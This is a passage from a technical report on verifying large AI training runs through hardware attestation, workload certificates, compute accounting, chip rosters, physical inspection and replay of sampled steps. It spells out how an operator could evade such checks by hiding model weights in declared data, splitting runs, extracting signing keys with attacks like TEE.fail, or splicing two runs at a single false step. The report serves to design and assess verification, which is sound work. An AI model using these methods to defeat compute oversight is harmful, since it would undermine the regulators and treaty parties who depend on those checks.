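| The machine loaded this program | Establishes it for a program in a CPU's TEE | The measurement can cover the whole software image |
| This program did this step | Supports it | The GPU's code arrives later, and the evidence doesn't describe what the GPU executed |
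| The step used this data | Supports it | A hash fixes the data but not how the program used it |
| The run used this much compute | Supports it, and sets a ceiling for the listed devices | The number of chips and the length of the run limit the total, but no chip signs a count of its operations |
| The operator trained nothing else | Provides no evidence | The record covers only the machines and work that the operator presents |

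### From genuine devices to a loaded program

For the first claim, a valid signature and certificate chain prove that a genuine chip answered the challenge, and the roster identifies which chip it was.

Evidence about firmware is nearly as strong, but it covers only the moment of loading, and the auditor also needs to know whether the approved firmware stayed in place over the following weeks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to show this. The manufacturer could issue an update that removes the option to turn off secure boot, or build in a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Surprise challenges are another option and would need less help from the manufacturer.

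A measurement can cover ordinary software too. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a cluster, and *C8s* (2026) describes a version that works inside confidential virtual machines. Before the operating system starts, the processor computes one hash over the firmware, the operating system, the other installed software and the deployed program.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, the signed report also covers any data that software inside the virtual machine adds. The hardware doesn't check whether these data are true. A step record is data of this kind, so an auditor can trust it only to the extent that the loaded program records its own work correctly.

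### What arrives after the measurement

Much of what determines a training step reaches the machine after startup: the GPU code, the settings, and the training text, which is about 26 trillion tokens in the example run. A startup measurement covers none of these unless the operator builds them into the software image.

The CPU controls the GPU by sending it kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software that launches a kernel doesn't check whether the kernel is the intended one. Some kernels don't exist as machine code at startup, because the software compiles them only when it needs them. An attacker can alter a kernel in the CPU's memory before launch, substitute another legitimate kernel from the same program, or change the number of threads that run it, which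 can change the result. Substitution could be hard to spot in training, where a program may carry several versions of one operation for different number formats. A list of approved kernels wouldn't catch the substitution, because it would include every version.

NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from writable memory, so an attacker who exploits a bug in a kernel may be able to run code that no measurement covered.

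WarpGuard, built by Lindenmeier and colleagues, extends attestation to execution. It records the path that each group of 32 threads takes through a kernel, as well as which kernel the CPU launched, from which point in its program, and with how many threads. A verifier compares these records with a map of permitted paths and launches. The system detected the attacks in their tests, with a slowdown they call moderate. But they ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, and their AI workloads ran trained models rather than training new ones. The design also relies on the operating system and GPU driver being trustworthy, and an operator under inspection controls both unless a TEE protects them.

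Even a complete record of those paths would omit many settings, such as the learning rate. Two steps with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 can run the same kernels along the same paths with the same number of threads.

To fix this, the measured program can hash everything it later receives before using it, and sign the hashes. This works only if nothing can enter the program without being hashed. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that produces signed records of training, therefore lets users supply inputs and parameters but not their own code, which could falsify the record. ByteDance's frequent manual restarts show that developers of large models change their code too often to accept such a rule.

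A signature can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's datasets, training scripts, software versions, hyperparameters, accelerator type, and start and end times. Each claim includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different one. A company that downloads the model can then see what its maker has said about it, but the signature will still be valid if the maker enters a false learning rate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* distinguishes whether the stored record is intact from whether the training computation was performed honestly. Signed hashes show whether the record is intact. To check the computation, the auditor needs to know what the program does with its inputs or repeat some of the work.

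### Correct hashes of misleading inputs

Even if the measured program hashes every batch correctly and signs the result, the operator wrote that program and could have made the training depend on undeclared inputs instead of the declared ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an attack in which the "training" program does no training. The operator first trains a model in secret on undeclared data, then encodes its weights in the text of the declared dataset. At each step, the program copies some of those weights from the batch into the model. Every hash in the record is correct, and a replay of the step would give the same result.

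The example run's batches could carry a model's weights this way. Each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 can carry 17 bits, so a batch of 100 million tokens can carry about 0.2 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model would fit into about 19,000 batches, or just over four days of the run. Text containing only encoded weights would look like noise, so a careful operator would hide less in each batch. At a tenth of the rate, the transfer would take 44 days.

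A developer can also disguise what a model is learning. A dataset might contain prohibited biological sequences encoded as harmless text, or the program might generate its real training data inside the cluster and use the declared text only as cover. Weights can also leave the cluster hidden in an output that looks ordinary.

One defence is to make the operator divide its program into functions with limited access to each other's data. In simplified form, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* requires that

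$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$, where $g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$.

Here $W_i$ denotes the weights before step $i$, $X_i$ the batch, $f$ the model, $L$ the loss function that measures the model's error, and $g_i$ the gradient. The update rule, $u$, receives only gradients, so it can't copy weights out of the text. The auditor can recompute the gradient with a function it trusts and can require the update rule to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters of Python. Common optimizers fit this form.

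The operator could then hide something only in $f$ or $L$. A loss function could, for example, pull the model towards a secret set of weights while appearing to measure its errors on the text. The auditor would concentrate its review on $f$ and $L$, probably with help from an AI model that reads code. The operator might also have to submit two versions of the program, one written for inspection and the fast one it used, and show that their outputs are sufficiently similar.

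The auditor can also examine the data. Encoded weights would probably disturb the usual frequencies of tokens, and an existing language model would predict them less accurately than ordinary text. The operator could trace a random sample of its data to public datasets or outside suppliers. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard similarly shows what percentage of a run's text it has found in known corpora. If it identified 95% of the example run's text, the remaining 5% couldn't carry a full two-trillion-parameter model in 60 days, though it could carry a smaller set of changes. None of these checks is conclusive, because somebody could have planted a message in the public dataset, and synthetic data may have no outside source.

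### Workload certificates

A training program that attests to its own work has an obvious conflict of interest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the chips' system software, meaning their firmware and operating system, should watch the operator's program and sign a certificate for each workload. Secure boot ensures that the chips run only system software that the auditor accepts. The procedure has four parts:

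1. **Declaration.** When the operator loads a workload, it states whether this is training or inference (running a finished model). It also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. It declares its code by loading it.
2. **Accuracy.** The system software checks that the declaration is true by analysing the code, the data in use, or both. During training, for example, the weights should take part in the exchanges that combine results from many GPUs.
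3. **Compliance.** The software checks that the model, data and code follow the rules, perhaps by confirming the result of a safety evaluation.
4. **Completeness.** The auditor checks that the operator has handed over every certificate.

The system software can do the accuracy and compliance checks itself, let the auditor run confidential tests in a TEE, or sign a log for the auditor to test later. Liu and Sharma's method can already record an evaluation in much the same way as a training step, but their verifier doesn't check the scoring.

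Certificates that describe a computation are difficult to make accurate. Finding the weights in memory is easy if the operator cooperates, but an operator that wants to mislead can scramble them, split them up or keep a second model beside the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists accurate certification as an open research problem, even when the auditor fully trusts the system software and that software can read the kernels and memory. It describes the open-source software that already produces such certificates as limited.

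For completeness, the paper suggests four methods that an auditor could combine.

| Method | How it works | Difficulty in the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | The chip counts its certificates in storage that it can only increase, such as fuses, and signs the count with the auditor's nonce | At one certificate an hour, a chip would need room for 8,760 a year |
| Continuous memory | The chip keeps certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it hasn't lost power, for example by returning a password that the auditor supplied at startup | Every restart clears the memory, and failures interrupt the run many times a day |
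| Compute accounting | Each certificate states the GPU-hours used, and the total has to match the GPU-hours available | A small gap represents a great deal of computing |
| Offline licensing | The chip loses some of its functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates arrived | The auditor could stop the run by withholding confirmation |

The operator could keep control of licensing by having a few of its own chips issue the confirmations while the auditor monitors those chips' communications. The auditor would then see every certificate but could not block any.

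A counter includes only the certificates that the system software started to produce. If the operator finds a way to run a chip without that software, the work goes unrecorded even though the count stays correct. Compute accounting can reveal the omission, because the GPU-hours spent on that work have no certificate.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to a whole data centre. A developer could prove that none of its workloads contributed to a prohibited run, and that together they account for the facility's full capacity, without revealing what the workloads were. An operator that ran only physics simulations could combine a month's certificates to show that its chips did no AI work. But this requires certificates for every kind of workload, because a developer could hide training in any exempt category.

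### Accounting for the example run

Take a peak of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for each GPU, roughly what a Blackwell GPU can do with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs achieve only part of the peak because the GPUs also wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the example run comes to

$73{,}728 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 5{,}184{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

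If the certificates account for 95% of the available time, the remaining 5% could have supplied $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The unaccounted time could be three days of the whole cluster, 3,686 GPUs throughout the run, or one second in every 20-second step.

A 5% allowance is far too high for a rule about large models, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is only 2.6% of the example run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that an operator could combine a small violation on known machines with another on hidden ones. It suggests halving the limit for each, which would leave 1.3%, or about 19 hours of the cluster's time. Genuine interruptions could take longer than that. Even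 at the lower failure rate estimated for this cluster, three-minute stalls would keep the GPUs waiting 4.4% of the time, so the system software would have to certify that they were idle.

Uncertainty about utilisation matters even more. The auditor can estimate the declared work from the step records, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the cluster trains a two-trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens per step, and every parameter handles every token, the whole run needs $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* converts declared work into time:

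$\text{GPU-hours explained} = \dfrac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$

The result depends on what the auditor thinks the cluster could have achieved.

| Assumed utilisation | Share of GPU-hours explained | Work that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | All | None |
| 40% | 81% | $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| 50% | 65% | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

An honest operator with inefficient software and a dishonest one with efficient software could submit the same record. If the auditor assumes 33% efficiency, the dishonest operator can hide a large run. If the auditor assumes 50%, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as commonly achieved in training, it will accuse the honest operator. The paper suggests basing the estimate on results from similar clusters and helping honest operators improve their efficiency, with compensation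 if necessary, but neither would reduce the error to 1.3%.

A signed count of operations would help show how much computation a chip performed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each using up part of a limited allowance as the chip works. The blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough.

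Even a perfect count of operations wouldn't show what they were for. Training software often recomputes intermediate results to save memory, which adds operations without adding to the declared work. An operator could also write wasteful code and hide a second training run among the extra operations. Sensors outside the chip can separately check its activity, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, finds that such a monitor can miss hidden training if the operator corrupts its initial calibration.

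A correct total can also understate the compute behind a model. A developer might train a larger model elsewhere and use its outputs to train the declared one, or start from weights that have already had months of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists these among the known ways around a compute threshold. The first entry in the step record shows whether the run started from existing weights, but how much the model learned from another model's outputs is much harder to quantify.

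### Chips and sites outside the record

Compute accounting, like the roster, covers only the machines that the auditor knows about, so the GPU-hours can add up perfectly while the operator trains a prohibited model on other machines.

There may be many such machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite work by Epoch AI that located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to a company, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal its location. A government could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, compared with fewer than 74,000 GPUs in the example cluster.

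Small sites are especially hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that. A site with 5,000 H100s, each with a peak of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, would pass the EU's threshold in 58 days at 40% utilisation. As algorithms improve, dangerous training will need less compute, so smaller sites will matter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or controlling those already under supervision.

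Several small sites can also train a model together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. That is far below frontier scale, but the methods are improving quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain in preference to searching for secret data centres. For known sites, it proposes limiting outside connections so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other and send text to users, but not gradients to another site.

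Splitting a run can hide its total compute even when every site is on a roster. An operator could divide the example run into 39 parts, each below $10^{25}$ FLOP, and declare them to different auditors as separate projects. Every part would have valid evidence and a complete chain of steps. If the parts ran one after another, an auditor with all the records would notice that one part began with weights another had produced. If they ran at the same time, the inputs to each step would have to include gradients or weights from other sites. An auditor with only one part would see an input of unknown origin and have to insist on an explanation.

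### How recent studies rate attestation

Reuel and colleagues list verifying compute workloads, verifying training data and proof of learning as separate open problems. The separation makes sense, since evidence that a GPU did some work doesn't establish which data it used or which model resulted.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. It gives workload attestation through TEEs, on-chip metering and proof of training its second-lowest grade, "requires R&D", at least for use against a determined state. This grade means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. Physical inspection gets the highest grade, "currently deployable". The paper names the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limit on TEEs, but the eight-GPU tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* have made that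 out of date. Encrypted links between GPUs still don't solve the problem of misleading code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts the security of current chips but is more hopeful about the long term, because other technical methods have to infer a computation from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects most of the methods it surveys to need years of research and suggests that inspectors with physical access could often substitute for them in the meantime.

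Koopmanschap and Barten are the most optimistic about known facilities, where they think supervision can work even as the compute threshold falls. They rely less on attestation than on inspectors on site, cameras, several independent checks on the chips and, if doubts remain, the power to shut the facility down.

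## How far the signing hardware can be trusted

An attested record is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign it. In the example cluster, those keys are inside machines that belong to the operator, which is also the party making the claims. The operator can open any tray, pays the guards and has the hardware for months. If it could copy a key out of a chip, it could sign any record it liked.

### Whom commercial attestation protects

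Vendors designed attestation mainly to protect cloud customers from the company that hosts them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) describes the assumed attacker as either an outsider who has broken into the cloud company's systems or a dishonest administrator there. Either one may control the host's operating system and capture traffic between the CPU and GPU. The design doesn't defend against attacks that seem impractical in that setting, such as opening the GPU's package to reach the memory inside, so the GPU protects its memory with access controls instead of encrypting it.

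Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set a similar limit. They say confidential mode should resist software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that taps the PCIe link or the connection to memory, but they treat "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

A training record reverses most of the assumptions behind this.

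| | Cloud customer | Training record |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | The cloud company | Usually the operator making the claims |
| What the attacker wants | To read or change the customer's work | To sign a false statement |
| Who wants the keys kept safe | The customer, and the cloud company for its reputation | The auditor, who is somewhere else |
| Time alone with the hardware | Until somebody notices | Months |

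*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND report that found the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Attackers can also target other parts of the server. The security company Eclypsium reports in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) that in October 2026 it and NVIDIA demonstrated how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

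### Physical attacks on CPUs

In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted signing keys from processors with TEEs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, each required physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment, and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes. The researchers then forged a quote with nonsense measurements for an Intel confidential virtual machine, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

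TEE.fail also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP with a newer protection, Ciphertext Hiding, switched on. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research. The researchers recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive.

The attack matters for GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers said that breaking the virtual machine also breaks GPU attestation. The GPU's own signature remains valid, but in the hourly protocol, a program in the CPU's TEE requests the GPU's report, sets up the encrypted sessions and signs the training steps. An operator with the CPU's key could run an altered version of that program outside any TEE and present a forged quote for the approved one. The accompanying GPU report would be genuine, even though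 the GPU could have been running something other than the signed training steps.

The published attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, so they don't establish how well the NVIDIA Vera CPUs that the protocol assumes would resist attack. An auditor would want independent tests of the Vera CPUs before relying on them.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of server processor and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts them out of scope for SEV-SNP and says AMD plans no mitigations. If NVIDIA has published a reply about the GPU result, it isn't easy to find. In an August 2025 white paper, which predates TEE.fail, NVIDIA promises protection against devices that tap memory, but it leaves protecting the CPU's memory to the CPU vendors,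 who say they don't protect it against attacks like these.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that fall outside its threat model. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules out mitigations for another physical attack, but in December 2025 the company released firmware for a flaw that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls this "defense-in-depth". Perhaps AMD treated this flaw differently because firmware could fix it. No such update is available for TEE.fail on Intel processors. The forum post says that microcode can't repair the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do.

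### What one stolen key is worth

The damage from a stolen key depends on its place in the certificate chain.

| Key | What a thief could sign | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Step-signing key of one tray | False hashes of that tray's weights | One tray, until the hour ends |
| Attestation key of one CPU | Quotes for any software, including new step-signing keys | One CPU, until revocation |
| Attestation key of one GPU | Reports that claim one particular firmware version | One GPU, until revocation |
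| Identity key of one GPU | Certificates for new attestation keys, and so reports for any firmware version | One GPU, until revocation |
| NVIDIA's key for certifying GPUs | Certificates for GPUs that don't exist | Any number of invented GPUs |

The 2025 attacks extracted the CPU's attestation key. Sending a fresh nonce doesn't protect an auditor against a stolen key, because the thief can sign the nonce as quickly as the real processor can.

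The roster limits the damage from a stolen key. Every quote of the kind that the researchers forged contains an identifier for the processor, so an auditor with the roster will accept forged quotes only for the machine whose key was stolen. Without the roster, an operator could use one stolen key to forge quotes for a whole data centre of machines that don't exist.

To forge the CPU evidence for the whole example cluster, the operator would need a key from each of 18,432 compute trays. If the processors were as vulnerable as those in the TEE.fail tests and each tray took 15 minutes, getting the keys would take one team 192 days, or 20 teams less than ten days. To hide a second run on 1% of the trays, one team could get the keys it needed in about two days.

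These figures weaken a common argument, made in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that a state's laboratory can break into individual chips but that doing so thousands of times is economically implausible. That is probably true of methods that require cutting a chip open, but much less obvious for one that costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. It may be more reassuring that everyone on 20 teams would have to keep the work secret.

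### Revocation and old records

When a vendor learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers will reject anything the key signs from then on. Revocation doesn't identify which older signatures were forged.

Suppose someone steals a tray's CPU key on day 20 of the example run and the vendor revokes it on day 45. The thief could sign an old challenge with a false record attached, but couldn't get the public log to issue a receipt dated day 10. So the tray's records from the first 20 days are safe, provided the operator published their roots on time. Everything the tray signed in the next 25 days, or 108,000 steps, is in doubt.

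The auditor will rarely know when the key was stolen. A revocation notice may include an estimate, but the vendor would need evidence to make one, and an operator that stole its own key has no reason to provide it. The operator could have stolen the key as early as the day it took delivery of the machine, before the run began. The tray's whole history is then in doubt, and so is its effect on the final model, because its gradients went into every step. Revoking the key can't show whether the tray computed those gradients correctly, so the auditor would have to check the computation itself.

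Firmware flaws are easier to deal with once found, because the evidence records the firmware version. Google reviewed the software module behind Intel's TDX in 2025 and found vulnerabilities in the latest production release. Intel says it has since fixed them, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Records from the affected versions would have looked valid until the review, but an auditor could now search for them and decide which training steps to re-examine.

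Replacing a stolen key isn't always possible. Nobody can rewrite the identity key fused into a GPU, so if that key is stolen, the GPU's attestations can no longer be trusted. An Intel processor can get a new identity through a factory reset, which also invalidates statements that others have signed about the old one. But if the physical weakness remains, the operator can steal the new key in the same way. Revoking every processor with the weakness would be thorough, but it would also cut off the honest customers who own them.

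### Dependence on the vendor

Even if no operator ever stole a key, an auditor would still have to trust NVIDIA, which certifies the GPUs' keys, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. NVIDIA could certify a key that isn't in any GPU, or approve firmware that reports false measurements. It could also discredit a true record by revoking the certificates of machines that had reported accurately.

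If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and both had clusters of NVIDIA GPUs, China would have to consider whether NVIDIA, an American company, might help an American operator forge a record, willingly or under orders. NVIDIA might also be told to revoke certificates in Chinese data centres. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese cluster built from Huawei's chips.

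*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that the US government could demand those keys through a national security letter, an order that forbids the recipient to tell anyone. The author admits that this is speculative, but a rival state would find it hard to refute from outside.

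NVIDIA denies that its GPUs contain backdoors or kill switches and argues that adding them would help hackers. It also acknowledges that some people suspect they already exist. Outsiders can do little to check. According to Gu and colleagues, the kernel module is the only open-source part of the GPU's confidential-computing system. They couldn't determine which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report, since NVIDIA's patents name one and a company presentation suggests another. This doesn't matter to a customer who trusts both processors, but a foreign inspector would reasonably ask how anyone could vouch for a signature without knowing which circuit made it.

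A backdoor could also enter at the factory or during packaging, without the vendor's knowledge, and every affected chip would still have a valid certificate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that states pose a more serious threat this way than by attacking individual chips, because one change could spread through a whole production run.

### Seals and inspections

Nobody expects to make a chip that a determined state can't break into. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a lower standard, that even a successful attack should leave evidence an inspector can find later. This standard is modelled on how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites.

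A tamper-evident enclosure around each tray would be one way to do this. There are also designs on paper for enclosures that erase the secrets inside, or permanently disable the chip, when someone breaks in. Their designers expect that strong physical security could take several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

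Repairs would complicate the use of seals. The example cluster would have between 1,270 and 3,540 interruptions in 60 days. If a third of them led to a replaced tray, roughly the share that Wan and colleagues found at ByteDance, technicians would remove about 420 to 1,180 trays. The simplest rule would be to ban opening trays during the run. Failed trays would go into locked storage until an inspector arrived, and the operator would need enough sealed spares to replace them.

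Inspectors could examine a random sample of trays. If the operator had tampered with 184 of them, or 1%, then 300 inspections would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had tampered with only ten, the chance would fall to 15%, and the inspectors would need to examine about 4,800 trays to get back to 95%. They would also have to recognise signs of tampering. An attack from outside the chip might leave no mark on the silicon once the attacker had removed the equipment, so a sample of unsealed trays could look clean even if the attacker had copied every key.

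*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives physical inspection its top readiness grade, which is a little generous for this purpose. It also describes a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect deception. The people who proposed the scheme don't think that level is feasible yet.

An inspector's findings could go into the record as a signed statement. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company that runs a machine signs a statement that it controls that processor. Such a statement is weak evidence when it comes from an operator under suspicion, but an inspector could sign a similar one after checking a seal. The tooling hadn't shipped when the forum post described it.

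Custody statements would be more useful when a developer rents its machines, because the developer can't open the trays and the cloud company has guards and a reputation to protect. A regulator might then accept attestation that it would reject from a developer with its own data centre, as long as it had grounds to believe that the developer and the cloud company weren't colluding. According to the post, a standard Intel quote from Google's cloud doesn't currently prove that the machine is in one of Google's buildings.

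### Open designs and public firmware

Seals don't protect against a dishonest vendor, so auditors also need to know what is in the chip. Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source designs for a root of trust, are usually suggested for this purpose. Engineers from two rival states could read the same design and look for flaws or hidden functions, which is why proposals for a separate processor to check AI chips recommend these designs.

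An open design doesn't guarantee that the factory built the chip to match it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design and getting vetted open designs into leading AI chips as unsolved problems. Even if NVIDIA adopted such a design, it could still certify a key that wasn't in any chip if it continued to issue all the certificates.

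Firmware raises the same problem. A vendor could be required to publish the hash of every version in an append-only log, and verifiers could reject any version not in the log. This would stop the vendor from secretly signing a special version for one customer, but it wouldn't show that the version everyone gets is trustworthy.

Google publishes the firmware for its Intel-based confidential virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements, so a customer can confirm that a machine runs the file Google intended. But Google hasn't released the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the file to compare hashes, and they can find out what it does only by reverse engineering. Source code and a reproducible build would let each side in a dispute compile its own copy, though Google's review of Intel's module suggests they should also expect to find mistakes.

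### More than one signer

If signers from different companies had to agree, an operator would need to compromise all of them. For example, a tray might carry a security module from each side in a treaty alongside the vendor's own chips. Having many signatures doesn't give this protection if one company made all the signers. In the example cluster, a rack produces 288 signed statements per round, but its GPUs, CPUs, switch chips, network cards and DPUs all come from NVIDIA. Even in a server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs, breaking the Intel part can be enough, because the GPU side relies on the CPU.

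Using several operators would be another form of independence. If they all run the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But each operator needs the weights and data, which gives competitors another place where they might steal them. A developer would probably refuse to share a frontier model this way.

States could also require joint approval for large runs, with the chips unable to start one until both sides have signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond.

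### Whether the gap is narrowing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues, with good reason, that the gap between commercial and treaty-grade attestation is narrowing. Commercial GPUs already have fused keys and secure boot, and newer ones encrypt the links between them. The paper also doesn't require the hardware to be perfectly secure. Cheating only has to cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave traces when states do it.

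Most of that progress, however, makes it harder for a host to spy on a customer and does less to stop an owner from stealing a key. WireTap worked against systems with DDR4 memory, and within a month TEE.fail had extended the result to DDR5 and the newest Intel and AMD processors. Both vendors then confirmed that they don't intend to defend against such attacks. The attack equipment costs about $1,000, far less than one of the GPUs whose record it could falsify. The hardware therefore fails the test of making cheating more expensive than compliance, even for ordinary companies, unless seals or guards raise the cost of cheating enough.

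*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* was written by someone who works for a company that builds on TEEs and so has an interest in their success. Asked whether a network of TEEs could be trusted with a billion dollars, the writer said no, but hoped that it eventually could be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion about treaties, that states will probably be able to get around the security features in chips until research advances considerably. Later improvements might not help the example cluster, because its 73,728 GPUs would keep the keys and circuits they were made with.

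## Checks that do not rely on the chips' word

If an operator can extract keys from its own chips, an auditor needs evidence that the operator can't forge with those keys. The auditor can repeat part of the training, monitor the cables and the power supply, or ask for a mathematical proof. The auditor still needs the record, because they have to know exactly what the operator claims before testing it.

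### Repeating sampled steps

To replay a step, the auditor loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step, runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the result with the record. A false step fails this test even if every signature on it is valid. Liu and Sharma's recorder replays steps on the trainer's own machines, but an auditor who distrusts those machines has to use others.

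If a share $f$ of the steps is false and the auditor replays $k$ steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

$1 - (1 - f)^k$.

With $f$ = 1% and $k$ = 300, this gives 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so sampling is attractive for long runs. In the example run, 1% would be 2,592 false steps, and 300 replays would repeat 0.12% of the training. The full cluster could do those replays in 100 minutes. An auditor with a hundredth of the GPUs would need about a week, if the smaller cluster were equally efficient.

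The operator must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check. In *OVIG*, the operator first commits to the saved states of the whole run. A public random number that appears only after this commitment helps determine which steps the auditor checks.

Saving the starting states takes a lot of storage. If the operator keeps only hourly checkpoints, the auditor has to replay about 90 steps on average to test a randomly chosen step, so 300 samples would repeat about a tenth of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, suggest saving the weights at every step but keeping only the most recent ones. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes. Keeping an hour of steps with their optimizer states would take about 5 petabytes in the example run. The auditor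 could pick one step from each hour before the operator deleted the rest, which would give 1,440 samples by the end of the run.

### One false join

Random sampling is a poor defence against an operator who needs only one false step. Suppose the operator trains a model on the declared data for 100,000 steps. On hidden machines, it also trains a second model of the same size, first on undeclared text and then on the declared data. The operator takes the beginning of the record from the first run and the rest from the second, so the only false step is the one where the two runs join.

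All but one of the 259,200 steps in this record are real training on the declared text, so they replay correctly. The false step is the join, where the weights before the step belong to the first model and the weights after it belong to the second. The auditor's 300 replays have a 0.12% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to replay 95% of the run.

*OVIG* links the saved states, so the operator cannot hide the join between two intervals. The join then has to be inside an interval, and replaying that interval would expose it. But an auditor who replays 5% of the intervals has only a 5% chance of including that one.

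The auditor could do better by choosing some intervals deliberately. One update normally changes a model very little, whereas two separately trained models have very different weights. The auditor could therefore measure the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no training, and replay the hours with the largest changes. An operator could avoid a sudden jump by blending one model into the other over 1,000 false steps, but 300 random replays would then have a 69% chance of catching the blend. Comparing checkpoints works less well if the two runs branched from a recent common checkpoint, since their weights may still be close.

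### Why honest replays differ

A replay can give a different result even if the operator was honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split them differently. The weights from a replay may therefore differ from the originals in their last digits, which is enough to give a completely different hash.

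*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that results still differed across three types of NVIDIA GPU even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. To remove the differences, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds intermediate results to 32 bits. This usually works, but a value almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers may round up on one GPU and down on another. In those cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

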